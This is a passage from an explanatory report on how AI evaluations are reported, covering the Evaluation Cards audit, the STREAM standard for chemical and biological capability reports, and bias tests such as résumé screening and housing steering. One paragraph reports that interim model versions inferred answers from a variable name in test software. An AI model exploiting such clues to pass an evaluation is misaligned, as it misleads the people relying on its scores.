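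Each score ends up on a path with up to five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a composite that reports several benchmarks together, a single benchmark, a split (a part of that benchmark) and a metric. Take the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Its path is

MATH family → Artificial Analysis → MATH-500 → advanced-math → accuracy

so the score is an accuracy on part of a 500-problem subset, published by Artificial Analysis. Without the path, a reader might take it for a score on all of MATH.

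The path still leaves out reasoning effort, so readers would have to look for it among the settings. According to the same paper, three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%, with the highest from Artificial Analysis. The 99.4% in the first example falls outside that range, perhaps because it refers to a different split or reasoning-effort level.

Matching names is also error-prone. When the team checked samples of 200 names of each type, the software had correctly matched 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If the errors were independent, it would get all three right only about 66% of the time. The share of results affected may be smaller, because these samples gave obscure names as much weight as common ones. A wrong match can make two different tests look like conflicting results, or hide a conflict by filing one test under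 two names. In the paper's example of a large conflict, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same model.

Even a successful match can attach the wrong details to a result. Writer's GPQA-Diamond result, for example, is matched to the description of the full GPQA benchmark, which has 448 questions. A reader who used that number would calculate a standard error of 1.7 points instead of 2.6.

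### Four signals and two views

Evaluation Cards calculates four signals from the joined data. The reproducibility signal checks whether a result includes the temperature and maximum output length. For agents, it also checks for the harness, the evaluation plan and limits such as time or steps. If any required field is blank, the system flags the result and lists the missing fields. This standard is low, because a non-agent result can pass without its prompt or harness version.

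The completeness signal is about the benchmark's documentation. It averages 28 fields:

$$C(b)=\frac{1}{28}\sum_{f=1}^{28}s(f,b)$$

Here $s(f,b)$ is 1 if field $f$ is filled in for benchmark $b$ and 0 if it is blank. A field with several parts can score in between, so two filled parts out of four count as 0.5. A bad benchmark can still score 100% if someone has documented it fully.

The provenance signal shows whether a result is first-party, third-party or collaborative, and marks scores that only the developer has reported. It also lists risks described in the benchmark's card.

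The comparability signal looks for large gaps between scores that share a model, benchmark and metric. It raises a flag if

$$\frac{\text{highest score}-\text{lowest score}}{\text{highest possible}-\text{lowest possible}}>0.05$$

which means a gap of more than five points on a percentage scale. The system applies this rule separately to results from different setups and to results from different parties.

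Readers can see the same data in two views. Researcher View lists missing settings, individual sources and the range of scores. Summary View, the default, uses plain language because the policy staff in the interviews said they had little time for technical detail. The paper gives this example of a reproducibility flag in plain language: "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." That sentence can be false, because the signal checks temperature and output length but not the prompt.

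Summary View also shows the median when a model has several scores on a benchmark. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B on MMLU-Pro, the paper shows scores of 76.4, 70.4 and 12.0 from three sources. The median of 70.4 looks reasonable, and a reader would have to switch views to see the 64-point spread.

### The audit

*Evaluation Cards* applied these signals to its whole snapshot:

| Finding | Result | Out of |
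|---|---|---|
| Results missing at least one basic reproducibility field | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Median completeness of benchmark documentation | 10.7% | 635 benchmarks |
| Pairs with only one reporting party | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark |
| Groups whose scores differ by more than 5% of the scale | 51.9% | 181 groups with scores from several organisations |
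| Basic fields filled in by developers | 0.0% | 180 pairs that developers and third parties both reported |
| Basic fields filled in by third parties | 16.6% | The same 180 pairs |

Maximum output length was missing from 95.6% of the combinations and temperature from 93.9%. Every agent result lacked both a plan and limits. The paper concludes that the reproducibility gap is widest when developers report their own results. The numbers show what a user of the database can find, but are weaker evidence of what developers published.

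### Blank fields are not always missing disclosures

The EvalEval Coalition got many of its results second-hand, from papers, model cards and leaderboards, according to its *What Evaluation Cards is built on*. In Every Eval Ever, 71% of runs come from alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing research papers, though the Evaluation Cards snapshot is smaller and may have a different mix. Someone who copies a score from a results table may not copy the temperature from an appendix. The converter for LLM Stats, a site that collects scores, keeps source links, prices and context lengths, but its description doesn't mention generation settings. The database could therefore have blank fields for settings that a developer published in full.

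The only way to measure this is to check the original documents. Suppose someone checked 200 flagged results and found both settings in 60 of the sources. The true share of results with a gap would then be closer to 68% than 96.5%. That would still be a serious problem, but better converters would be part of the solution.

The comparison between developers and third parties is especially open to doubt. The developers' average of exactly 0.0% over 180 pairs seems to reflect how first-party scores enter the database more than a habit shared by every developer. When third parties submit harness logs, their settings are copied automatically, but a score taken from a developer's announcement may include no settings. A fairer test would compare what each side wrote in its own report.

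IBM Research makes a similar unsupported claim when it writes that model providers identified the platform serving their model just 2% of the time. That figure covers all the rows in Every Eval Ever, whoever reported them. The platform appears 27% of the time when each of the 31 formats has equal weight. The article's next figure, under 25% for temperature, also gives the formats equal weight, so it isn't comparable to the 2%.

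The quickstart guide to *Evaluation Cards* goes further, calling an undisclosed detail a claim "deliberately not made". A blank field can't show intent, and sometimes it isn't an omission, because some reasoning models don't let users set a temperature. On the other hand, the two-field test is so lenient that many results that pass it still couldn't be rerun.

The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reports that 78% of the 134,652 results in a larger snapshot on the coalition's website leave at least one applicable setup item undisclosed. The earlier figure was 96.5%, but both the collection and the test seem to have changed, so the drop doesn't show that developers have become more open. The coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* lists the items that now count, including reasoning budget, harness version and number of attempts.

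The 10.7% median for benchmark documentation reflects how many benchmarks the coalition has covered more than how well people document them. The median equals three of the 28 fields, and the median benchmark has no card, since only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a matching one from Auto-BenchmarkCards. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card score 93% on completeness and the rest score 11%. If the coalition generated cards for another 107 benchmarks, just over half would have one, and the median would probably rise far above 10.7% without the benchmarks' makers adding any documentation.

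### Single sources and conflicting scores

The finding that 98.2% of pairs have only one reporting party is probably more reliable. The collection is incomplete, and failed name matches may hide some second reports, but these problems would have to be enormous for multiple reports to be common. The single source is often not the developer. In the larger snapshot, 92% of results are third-party, and in the June snapshot, developers supplied only 27 of GPT-5's 213 results. A lone third-party score is not influenced by the developer's interest in a high number, but nobody has checked it for mistakes.

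The 51.9% disagreement rate means that 94 of 181 groups crossed the threshold. The same paper also reports disagreement in just 7.2% of the about 900 pairs with several reporting parties, but most of those pairs apparently had no scores on the same metric to compare, so they could not be flagged. The 51.9% is the better estimate of how often comparable scores conflict, but it covers a tiny and unrepresentative part of the database. In the larger snapshot, the rate of disagreement between parties is 21%.

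Some of the flags may also be noise, because the 5% threshold takes no account of a benchmark's size. Suppose two organisations test the same model with identical settings, and it has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly on any attempt. Miller's unpaired standard error for comparing two model versions also applies here, and it makes the chance of a false flag depend heavily on the number of questions:

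| Questions | Chance of a gap above five points |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 63% |
| 198 | About 23% |
| 1,000 | About 0.5% |

These are close to worst cases, since a model usually gets some questions right every time and others wrong every time, which makes its score steadier. Still, on a 30-question mathematics exam, a difference of two answers is enough to trigger the signal. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so random variation can't plausibly explain a five-point gap there. Even a two-point gap would point to a real difference in setup, but it wouldn't trigger the signal.

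## Reporting tests of dangerous capabilities

Developers use dangerous capability tests to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards, so misleading results can do more harm than a misleading MMLU-Pro score, which may lead someone to choose a slightly worse model. These tests measure, for example, how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safety measures than the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic later decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because its capabilities had increased so much, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra needed stronger safeguards before release because it had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

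A developer may release a model with too little protection if a test understates its dangerous capabilities, or withhold a useful model if the test overstates them. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Details matter most when a model is close to a threshold. Anthropic called its finding on Claude Mythos 5's ability to help create novel chemical or biological weapons "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Outsiders can rarely rerun such tests, so they depend on the model report, which some laws now require.

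### What STREAM requires

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025 for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. It began as a checklist by one of its authors, Luca Righetti of the research organisation GovAI. The three lead authors expanded the checklist separately, merged their drafts, and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They changed or dropped criteria that reviewers considered too sensitive. Five people also scored two real model reports with a near-final version, which showed where the wording needed to be clearer.

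The standard has 28 criteria in six categories:

| Category | Criteria | What a report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and type of attacker in question, scores that would show the capability is present or absent, a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number and format of questions, origin of the answer key, who or what graded the answers, agreement between graders |
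| Elicitation | 3 | Exact model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, uncertainty and number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores and how the evaluators obtained them, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | 5 | Conclusion about risk, evidence that would have changed it, near-term forecast, time available to study the results, disagreements |

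Some criteria are alternatives. Three apply to human graders and three to LLM judges, and three apply to tests with a human baseline and two to tests without one. Counting only one set from each pair leaves at most 23 criteria.

A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and one point, which is full credit, for providing a longer list of details. For an LLM judge, the minimum is to name the base model, and full credit also requires saying whether the evaluators modified it. The entry "GPT-4" on Meta's sheet for MT-Bench would therefore probably earn half a point. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion that applies. The information also has to be in the model report, so a human score in the benchmark's original paper doesn't count. This makes reports longer, but it saves readers from combining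 documents that may describe different versions of a test.

A report has to list at minimum the prompting methods, sampling method, and any tools or scaffold used for elicitation. Full credit also requires details such as the temperature and the limits on time and tokens. Differences in sampling rules alone can make scores hard to compare. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), one developer counted a cybersecurity task as solved if any of 12 attempts worked, but scored multiple-choice biology questions by consensus among 32 answers.

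McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the effect of elicitation with an invented model. It scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with a better scaffold, and 63.7% when it also has higher limits and only the best of five answers to each question counts. The experts, also invented, average 62%, so the model looks clearly worse than them at the first score and about as good at the last. The last score may overstate how well a novice attacker would do with the model, because the evaluators picked the best answer by grading all five, and a novice might not know which one to trust.

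The baseline criteria require similar detail about people. A report should state who the experts were, how the evaluators recruited them, how long they had, which tools they could use and what motivated them. Rushed or bored experts do badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. "Expert" is also a broad term, and a biologist from the wrong specialty may score little better than a student.

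A report also needs a measure of uncertainty for both scores. The invented model's 95% interval is 42.1% to 52.5%, and the interval for the 15 experts is 51.7% to 72.3%. These overlap, which readers might take to mean that the difference could be noise. But the standard errors are about 2.65 and 5.26 points, so the experts' lead is

$$14.7\pm1.96\sqrt{2.65^2+5.26^2}\approx14.7\pm11.5$$

points. The experts are very probably better, but their lead could be 3 points or 26. Most of this uncertainty comes from having only 15 experts, so running the model more often would hardly reduce it.

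To meet another criterion, falsification, the developer must state what evidence would have changed its conclusion. In the standard's example, a fictional developer would have raised its risk rating if at least three of five conditions had held. Two of the conditions were that the model beat the average expert on two or more benchmarks and that it improved novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. For full credit, the developer must also state whether it registered its conditions in advance, but a truthful "no" is enough.

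Evaluators should also explain how much a single test can prove. If a test is easier than the real task, a low score is good evidence that the model lacks the capability, but a high score is only weak evidence that the model has it.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard and several generations of models, so the findings describe past reporting practice. For most tests, two analysts separately checked each criterion and recorded their reasons. Because time was short, only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three authors then met to resolve disagreements, settling a few by majority vote, and sent each company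 a summary for comment.

Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were met only in part. No report even partly met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what would have falsified the conclusion.

The figure of 16 combines the best result for each criterion from any test in any report, so individual tests scored much lower. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The highest count for any test was 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. Reed and colleagues also chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that one developer mentioned expert-designed tests but gave no numerical results.

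Many of the gaps would have been easy to fill. Unlike the other two developers, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology results, but it left out the human scores that they both included. Its chart compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the results looked much more worrying, because Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the rest. However, the added comparison is flawed, as Reed and colleagues disclose, because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model.

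### The same virology test in two formats

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, measures whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory experiments. OpenAI's o3 report used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. On this version o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that the newer model was no better at virology.

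SecureBio recommends a harder version of the test, in which the model has to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. When it tested o1 and o3 this way, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. If both runs used the full set of 322 questions, the standard error of the difference is at most about 3.8 points, so the nine-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Guessing is much less useful in the harder version. With five statements, a random guess is right 20% of the time if the model picks one answer, but only about 3% of the time if it can pick any combination of one or more. The harder version also magnifies small differences in knowledge. Suppose a model judges each of five statements correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole question right is $q^5$, and

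$$0.81^5\approx0.35,\qquad 0.85^5\approx0.44$$

An improvement of only four points per statement would therefore be enough to produce the nine-point gap.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have hidden this improvement because both models had reached its practical ceiling. But the format was not the only difference, since OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions and SecureBio ran the later comparison itself. The o3 report came out before SecureBio published its recommendation, so OpenAI was not ignoring it. The report stated that the model chose a single answer, but it would have been more useful if it had also warned that this made the test easier and might hide progress.

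### Model reports in 2026

As of December 2026, STREAM seems to have no newer version and no extension to other risks. GovAI's page for the standard by McCaslin and colleagues still describes only chemical and biological tests. It is also hard to find a developer that says it uses STREAM. OpenAI's biological results for GPT-6 Astra don't mention it, and neither does Anthropic's description of its biological tests for Claude Mythos 5.1. Both include details that the standard calls for, but the companies may have added them for other reasons.

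OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses SecureBio's harder virology format. It gives the number of questions, describes who wrote them and reports that 36 virologists averaged 22.1%. It also gives an "indicative threshold" of 31%, about the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.8%. In 2025, Reed and colleagues noted that OpenAI already used such thresholds internally and encouraged the company to share them more publicly.

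The card still has some of the old gaps. Astra passed the thresholds on three of four tests, and OpenAI decided to treat it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level below Critical. The card doesn't specify how many test results would have had to be different to change that rating. Its description of the four tests includes no sample questions or confidence intervals, and it describes elicitation only in general terms.

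The missing intervals matter most for the test Astra didn't pass, which has 108 questions about laboratory protocols. Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% if refusals count as correct answers, and the threshold was 54%. For a single run, the 95% interval around the higher figure goes up to about 55%. The threshold is also uncertain, because it comes from only 19 scientists. These results therefore don't clearly show that Astra was below expert level on this test, although the other three results would probably have led to the same rating anyway.

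Refusals make these scores harder to interpret. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3%, below the 80% threshold, but 90% when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct. These figures correspond to 38 and 54 questions. SecureBio's results in the same card use a different method, which leaves refused questions out altogether. If $c$ is the number of correct answers, $r$ the number of refusals and $n$ the number of questions, the three possible scores are

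$$\frac{c}{n}=\frac{38}{60}\approx63\%,\qquad \frac{c+r}{n}=\frac{54}{60}=90\%,\qquad \frac{c}{n-r}=\frac{38}{44}\approx86\%$$

assuming the original score marked all 16 refusals as wrong. OpenAI calls its version "refusal-adjusted" and the card calls SecureBio's "refusal-corrected", so readers could easily mistake one for the other. OpenAI's is a cautious upper bound. SecureBio's method is a good estimate only if the refused questions are about as difficult as the rest.

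*FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, reports how often a model refuses harmful requests and how severe its answers are when it complies. Suppose two models' answers both average 0.8 on a severity scale from 0 to 1, but one model answers 1% of requests and the other 90%. The average severity over all requests, counting refusals as 0, is 0.008 for the first and 0.72 for the second. Reporting only the 0.8 would make the two models look equally dangerous.

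OpenAI also discloses why it is retiring some tests. In one, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many did. Some interim versions of Astra worked out that there was only one, because a variable name in the test software contained "single_true". Other evaluators can now check their own tests for similar clues.

To assess Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied heavily on experts who worked with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. Anthropic reported this disagreement and concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for novel weapons. The card's summary of findings states that all the evaluations in the section used the final version, but its detailed account attributes several scores to an earlier version without safeguards.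 STREAM's first elicitation criterion is meant to prevent such confusion about which version was tested.

An outside review, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model probably did not cross the threshold. But it noted that on one biological design task, people could spend two to three hours, while the model was limited to two hours of tool use and a million tokens. The reviewers estimated that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, and suspected that a larger budget would have improved the model's score. They could raise this concern only because Anthropic had published the budgets for both people and the model.

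The Mythos 5.1 report also shows a limitation of STREAM. The standard covers benchmarks, but Anthropic's conclusion depended mostly on expert judgement. McCaslin and colleagues offer preliminary advice on human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help, but they do not set criteria for them. A report can get full credit while describing other important evidence only briefly, even if the developer's conclusion rests mainly on that evidence. This gap will matter more as models saturate the benchmarks. OpenAI is already considering retiring two of the four tests behind Astra's High rating.

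### Redaction and attestation

Some details are too dangerous to publish because they could help someone cause harm. These information hazards include certain test questions, a model's best answers to them, and methods for bypassing its safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues therefore let developers redact most of a sample question, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. Their invented example removes the names and technical steps but keeps the question's structure, its difficulty relative to the rest of the test, and the approximate length of the missing passages.

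Even a heavily redacted sample question can be useful. The Claude Opus 4 report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but no sample question. Reed and colleagues point out that readers couldn't tell whether the test required recalling facts or reasoning and planning. Publishing one question also risks putting much less of the test into future training data than publishing the whole set would.

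In cybersecurity, redactions can be temporary. OpenAI withheld the names of products in which Astra had found flaws because some systems might still be unpatched. Once those systems are patched, there is less reason for secrecy. Biological information usually stays dangerous because there is no equivalent of a software patch.

If redaction would remove too much, STREAM lets a developer give the missing details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and rely on that body's attestation. The developer loses no credit for the omission as long as its report says it has done this. Confirming that a developer shared its prompts shows very little, so an attestation is much more informative if it includes the statement Reed and colleagues suggest, that the elicitation followed good practice.

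Attestation also depends on the attester's independence. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard it helped develop with other evaluators. It discloses its funding and what access it had, and says publicly if that access was inadequate. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but can't remove unfavourable findings, and SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. These terms give readers more reason for trust than METR's agreement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which required OpenAI to approve the post before publication.

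Some evaluators publish their own results, which lets readers check the developer's summary. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* appeared separately from OpenAI's system card. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio stated that it had access for only about a week, from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the biological content filter off. In cybersecurity, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on one set of tasks rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for Astra, which matches OpenAI's account. But the developer usually decides whether outside testing happens. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves companies much discretion. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of its chemical and biological risk findings,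 although the company had outside reviews in other risk areas.

Attestation can replace public detail where publication would be dangerous, but it is a poor substitute elsewhere. The number of questions, the answer format, the human scores and the confidence intervals usually would not help an attacker. Outsiders have also found problems in these details, as with the virology format and the budget for Mythos 5.1. One attester with a week of access could easily miss such problems, and nobody else could look for them.

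Public detail also has limits. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 could suspect that its budget was too small, but they couldn't test whether a larger one would have changed the score. They recommend giving an outside assessor all the non-public data behind the risk decision, and answers to follow-up questions, so that the assessor can publish a conclusion. Such an assessor would do much more than confirm that some missing details exist. The reviewers cite an earlier SecureBio review of an Anthropic risk report as a model.

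McCaslin and colleagues also do not expect developers to publish proprietary methods. This makes the standard easier for companies to accept, but a redaction may then protect only a trade secret and not public safety. A developer could reduce suspicion by giving the reason for each redaction. Four of STREAM's eight authors work for METR or SecureBio, which both do this kind of outside testing. They know the practical problems well, but their organisations could also benefit if attestation became routine.

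## Reporting evaluations of bias and ethical impact

Tests for bias rarely contain anything too dangerous to publish, so developers have less reason to withhold details about them than about biological weapons tests. Even so, two-thirds of the 186 release reports in one survey included no bias evaluation, and developers that do report one may give only a single score. That score means little unless readers know what kind of unfairness the test was meant to measure and which groups it compared.

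### Two kinds of discrimination

Evaluators have borrowed two ideas from US discrimination law. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. In a language model, it shows up as different outputs when only group membership changes. To test for it, an evaluator writes pairs of prompts that are identical except for the signal of group membership. Let $y_i(a)$ be 1 if the model gives a favourable answer to prompt $i$ for someone from group $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. Over $n$ prompts, the net difference between groups $a$ and $b$ is

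$$T=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i(a)-y_i(b)\right]$$

$T$ can be zero even if the model treats the groups differently, because it may favour $a$ on some prompts and $b$ on just as many others. A report should also give the share of pairs with different answers. Some pairs will differ by chance, so the evaluator also needs to repeat prompts to measure how often the answer changes when the prompt stays the same.

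Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, tested for racial bias in a hiring scenario. They had GPT-4o write 250 résumés without names, then made four copies of each, with stereotypically White, Black, Asian and Hispanic names. Five small language models summarised the résumés, and another model, playing a hiring manager, decided from each summary whether to offer an interview. With summaries from Llama-2-7B, White candidates got interviews about five percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic candidates with the same résumés, or 12 to 13 extra interviews out of 250. Zollo and colleagues present this as a plausible scenario, not a realistic simulation of hiring.

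Disparate impact means that a system produces unequal outcomes across groups even though its rules look neutral. To test for it, an evaluator runs the system on a realistic set of cases and compares the rates of good outcomes:

$$R=\frac{\text{share of group } b \text{ with a good outcome}}{\text{share of group } a \text{ with a good outcome}}$$

If a tool recommends 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women for interview, $R$ is 0.7. As a rule of thumb, US hiring guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as deserving scrutiny. A low ratio doesn't settle whether the system is illegal. Zollo and colleagues explain that an employer can justify some disparities by business need, but must stop using the tool if a less discriminatory one would meet the same need. Comparing several models can reveal such an alternative. In the résumé experiment, Gemma-2-2B produced a gap of less than two points.

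A system can pass one bias test and fail another. For example, a résumé screener that ignores names but marks applicants down for career breaks would pass a name-swapping test, yet it might still reject more women than men. A report therefore needs to state which test was used, not just that the system was tested for bias.

### A 20-point gap behind a 90% average

A model can also fail a group by answering its questions less accurately. Suppose a benchmark has 900 questions written in one dialect and 100 in another, and a model gets 92% of the first set and 72% of the second right. Its overall score is

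$$0.9\times92\%+0.1\times72\%=90\%$$

The average hides a 20-point gap in accuracy between the two groups. Speakers of the second dialect get a wrong answer 28% of the time, three and a half times as often as everyone else. If accuracy for this smaller group fell by another ten points, the overall score would drop only from 90% to 89%. Ai2 reported a single safety average for OLMo 2, so readers could not check it for similar gaps.

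Reporting the two scores separately reveals the gap, but 100 questions measure the smaller group's accuracy only roughly. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.72\times0.28}{100}}\approx0.088$$

or about 9 points either way, compared with 1.8 points for the larger group. The margin for the gap itself is also about 9 points, so the true gap is probably somewhere between 11 and 29. There is little doubt that the model does worse on the second dialect, but it is unclear whether the problem is moderate or severe. Adding more questions in the first dialect would barely help. To get the smaller group's margin down to three points, the evaluator would need about 860 questions in the second dialect.

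Splitting the 100 questions further, for example by the speaker's age and sex, would make the margins of error even wider. Precise results are therefore harder to get for Black women over 60, for example, than for Black people, women and older people separately. A report can show how many items each row of a table represents, but adding rows won't solve the problem.

### What readers need to know about a bias test

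A report on a bias evaluation should cover at least the following:

| Field | What to state |
|---|---|
| Groups | Which groups the test compares and which it leaves out |
| Signal | How the prompt conveys membership: a stated identity, a name, a dialect |
| Languages | Every language tested, and whether the items are translations |
| Prompts | All templates, the number of repeats, and the model that wrote any attack prompts |
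| Metric | The formula, the comparison group, and which part of the answer counts |
| Refusals | The number for each group and how they affect the score |
| Precision | Sample size and margin of error for each group and for each gap |
| LLM judge | Version, prompt, and agreement with human graders for each group |

How a prompt signals race matters because a model may be more careful when the prompt states someone's race than when a name only suggests it. Names are more realistic, but they can also suggest age or social class, so a difference in treatment may not be due to race alone.

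*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) measured how much prompts affect the results of bias tests. Eight models answered five questions with the same meaning about each of 200 stereotype statements. For 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement, the answer changed with the wording. Some of this variation is noise, since answers changed 6.3% of the time across three identical prompts, even at a temperature of zero, compared with 10.5% across three different wordings. The format of the task affected rankings more than the wording did. Rewriting the statements in the style of four existing bias tests reversed the order of 9 of the 28 pairs of models.

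Spreading responses over many templates reduces this problem without requiring more responses. Gan and colleagues compared ways of allocating 200 responses per model, using the average over 72,000 responses per model as the reference. When all 200 responses came from one template, the bias score was off by 10.6 points on average. When they spread the responses at random over all the templates, the error fell to 1.9 points.

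A metric can also fail to detect the harm at all. Zollo and colleagues first scored the résumé summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference text. Each of the five models scored about equally well for every racial group, and Llama-2-7B had the highest average. A developer could have chosen Llama-2-7B on that basis and accurately reported that it performed equally across groups. Differences in the summaries' length and tone were a better indicator of the gap in interviews.

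Evaluators should count refusals separately because refusing one group more often can itself be unfair. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions from one group and answers 63 of the other 70 correctly. It refuses 10 of 100 from another group and answers 81 of the other 90 correctly. If the evaluator leaves out refusals, both groups score 90%. If refusals count as failures, the scores are 63% and 81%. On a stereotype test, the way refusals are scored can make a model look less biased. When Gan and colleagues classified models' explanations, they reasonably counted a refusal as no evidence of bias, but under that rule a model that refused everything would look perfectly fair.

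An LLM judge creates a further problem. A judge's constant bias cancels out when it grades two versions of the same model, but its bias may differ between groups. If $q_a$ and $q_b$ are the true scores and $h_a$ and $h_b$ are the judge's errors, the measured gap is

$$(q_a+h_a)-(q_b+h_b)=(q_a-q_b)+(h_a-h_b)$$

A judge that is biased against a dialect will therefore create a gap where none exists, or widen a real one. Gan and colleagues used a majority vote of three judges and had two people code samples of 80 and 300 responses as a check. This is good practice, although high overall agreement could still hide poor agreement for one group. Zollo and colleagues checked their simulated hiring manager more directly by having Llama-2-7B summarise résumés without names and adding the names only afterwards. The manager's decisions were much less biased, which suggests that most of the discrimination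 came from the summaries.

The model that writes attack prompts can matter just as much. Zollo and colleagues used seven models to write questions meant to provoke offensive statements about women, and tried them on four chatbots. Llama3-8B looked the worst across all the questions combined, but the best on those written by Mistral-7B alone. A developer could pick that one test in good faith, or could try all seven and publish the most flattering result.

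### The housing evaluation and the letter to NIST

On March 31, 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups sent NIST a letter about its draft guidance on benchmark evaluations. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that signed the letter, wrote that NFHA led the effort. The letter drew on NFHA's housing evaluation, which tested for steering (guiding buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race). The US Fair Housing Act prohibits steering.

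The letter gives no figures from that evaluation. The fullest account appears to be *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026), an audit of seven models that NFHA's lab published in June. The two don't match perfectly, because the letter mentions a judge model and the paper doesn't. Some of the letter's points may come from the lab's earlier work on property descriptions. In that project, *Assessing Sources of Bias* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2025) used 800 listings and six prompt conditions, and found that the sentiment of the descriptions hardly changed.

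Fair housing groups test human estate agents by sending them buyers with similar needs but different backgrounds, and the audit adapts this method. Samad and colleagues asked each model to act as an estate agent and suggest five zip codes to someone moving from out of state. The prompt described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or White, or didn't mention race. The researchers used a basic prompt, a second that added one of four sets of preferences, and a third that also told the model to infer the buyer's priorities. They ran every combination 20 times for each of Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York, which produced 2,880 responses per model and 20,160 in total.

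They then calculated the rank correlation between how often a model recommended a zip code to buyers from one group and that group's share of the zip code's residents. A correlation near 1 means that the model mostly sent buyers to areas where their own group was largest. Seven models, four cities, three groups and three prompts give 252 possible correlations. The paper's tables list 63 as statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 13. Of the 63, 50 are positive, meaning that the model tended to favour areas with more residents of the buyer's own group. The other 13 are negative, and nine of those are in Houston. The highest correlation was 0.90, for Mistral Large's recommendations to Black buyers in Los Angeles.

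The clearest example comes from Chicago, where GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 recommended areas to families who wanted good schools, parks and a strong sense of safety. For Black buyers, the models mainly recommended majority-Black areas on the South Side, many of which scored poorly on an index of income, employment and similar measures. For other buyers with the same wishes, they mostly recommended areas on the North Side, where scores were generally better. This is disparate treatment as defined above, because only the buyer's stated race differed.

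Some of the other results are harder to interpret. Samad and colleagues calculated each group's correlation separately, so a model that gave every buyer the same list of mostly White zip codes would seem to steer White buyers even though it treated everyone alike. They report that steering usually became more common once the prompt included preferences, but the preference prompts had four times as many runs as the basic one, so some of the increase may reflect more data. The paper includes all its prompts and gives p-values, but no margins of error or count of refusals. The models are several generations old, and Samad and colleagues point out that real users more often reveal their race indirectly.

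In *Racial Steering by Large Language Models*, Liu, So and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-4 168,000 prompts about renting and buying in ten US cities. They found that it steered homeseekers by race, including steering minority homeseekers towards areas with fewer opportunities. The variation between cities is probably the most useful finding for anyone writing a reporting standard. An evaluator who tested only Los Angeles would have found Black buyers steered towards Black areas, while one who tested only Houston with the preference prompt would have found the opposite.

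The letter's signatories wanted NIST to make several changes for uses such as housing, lending, employment and criminal justice:

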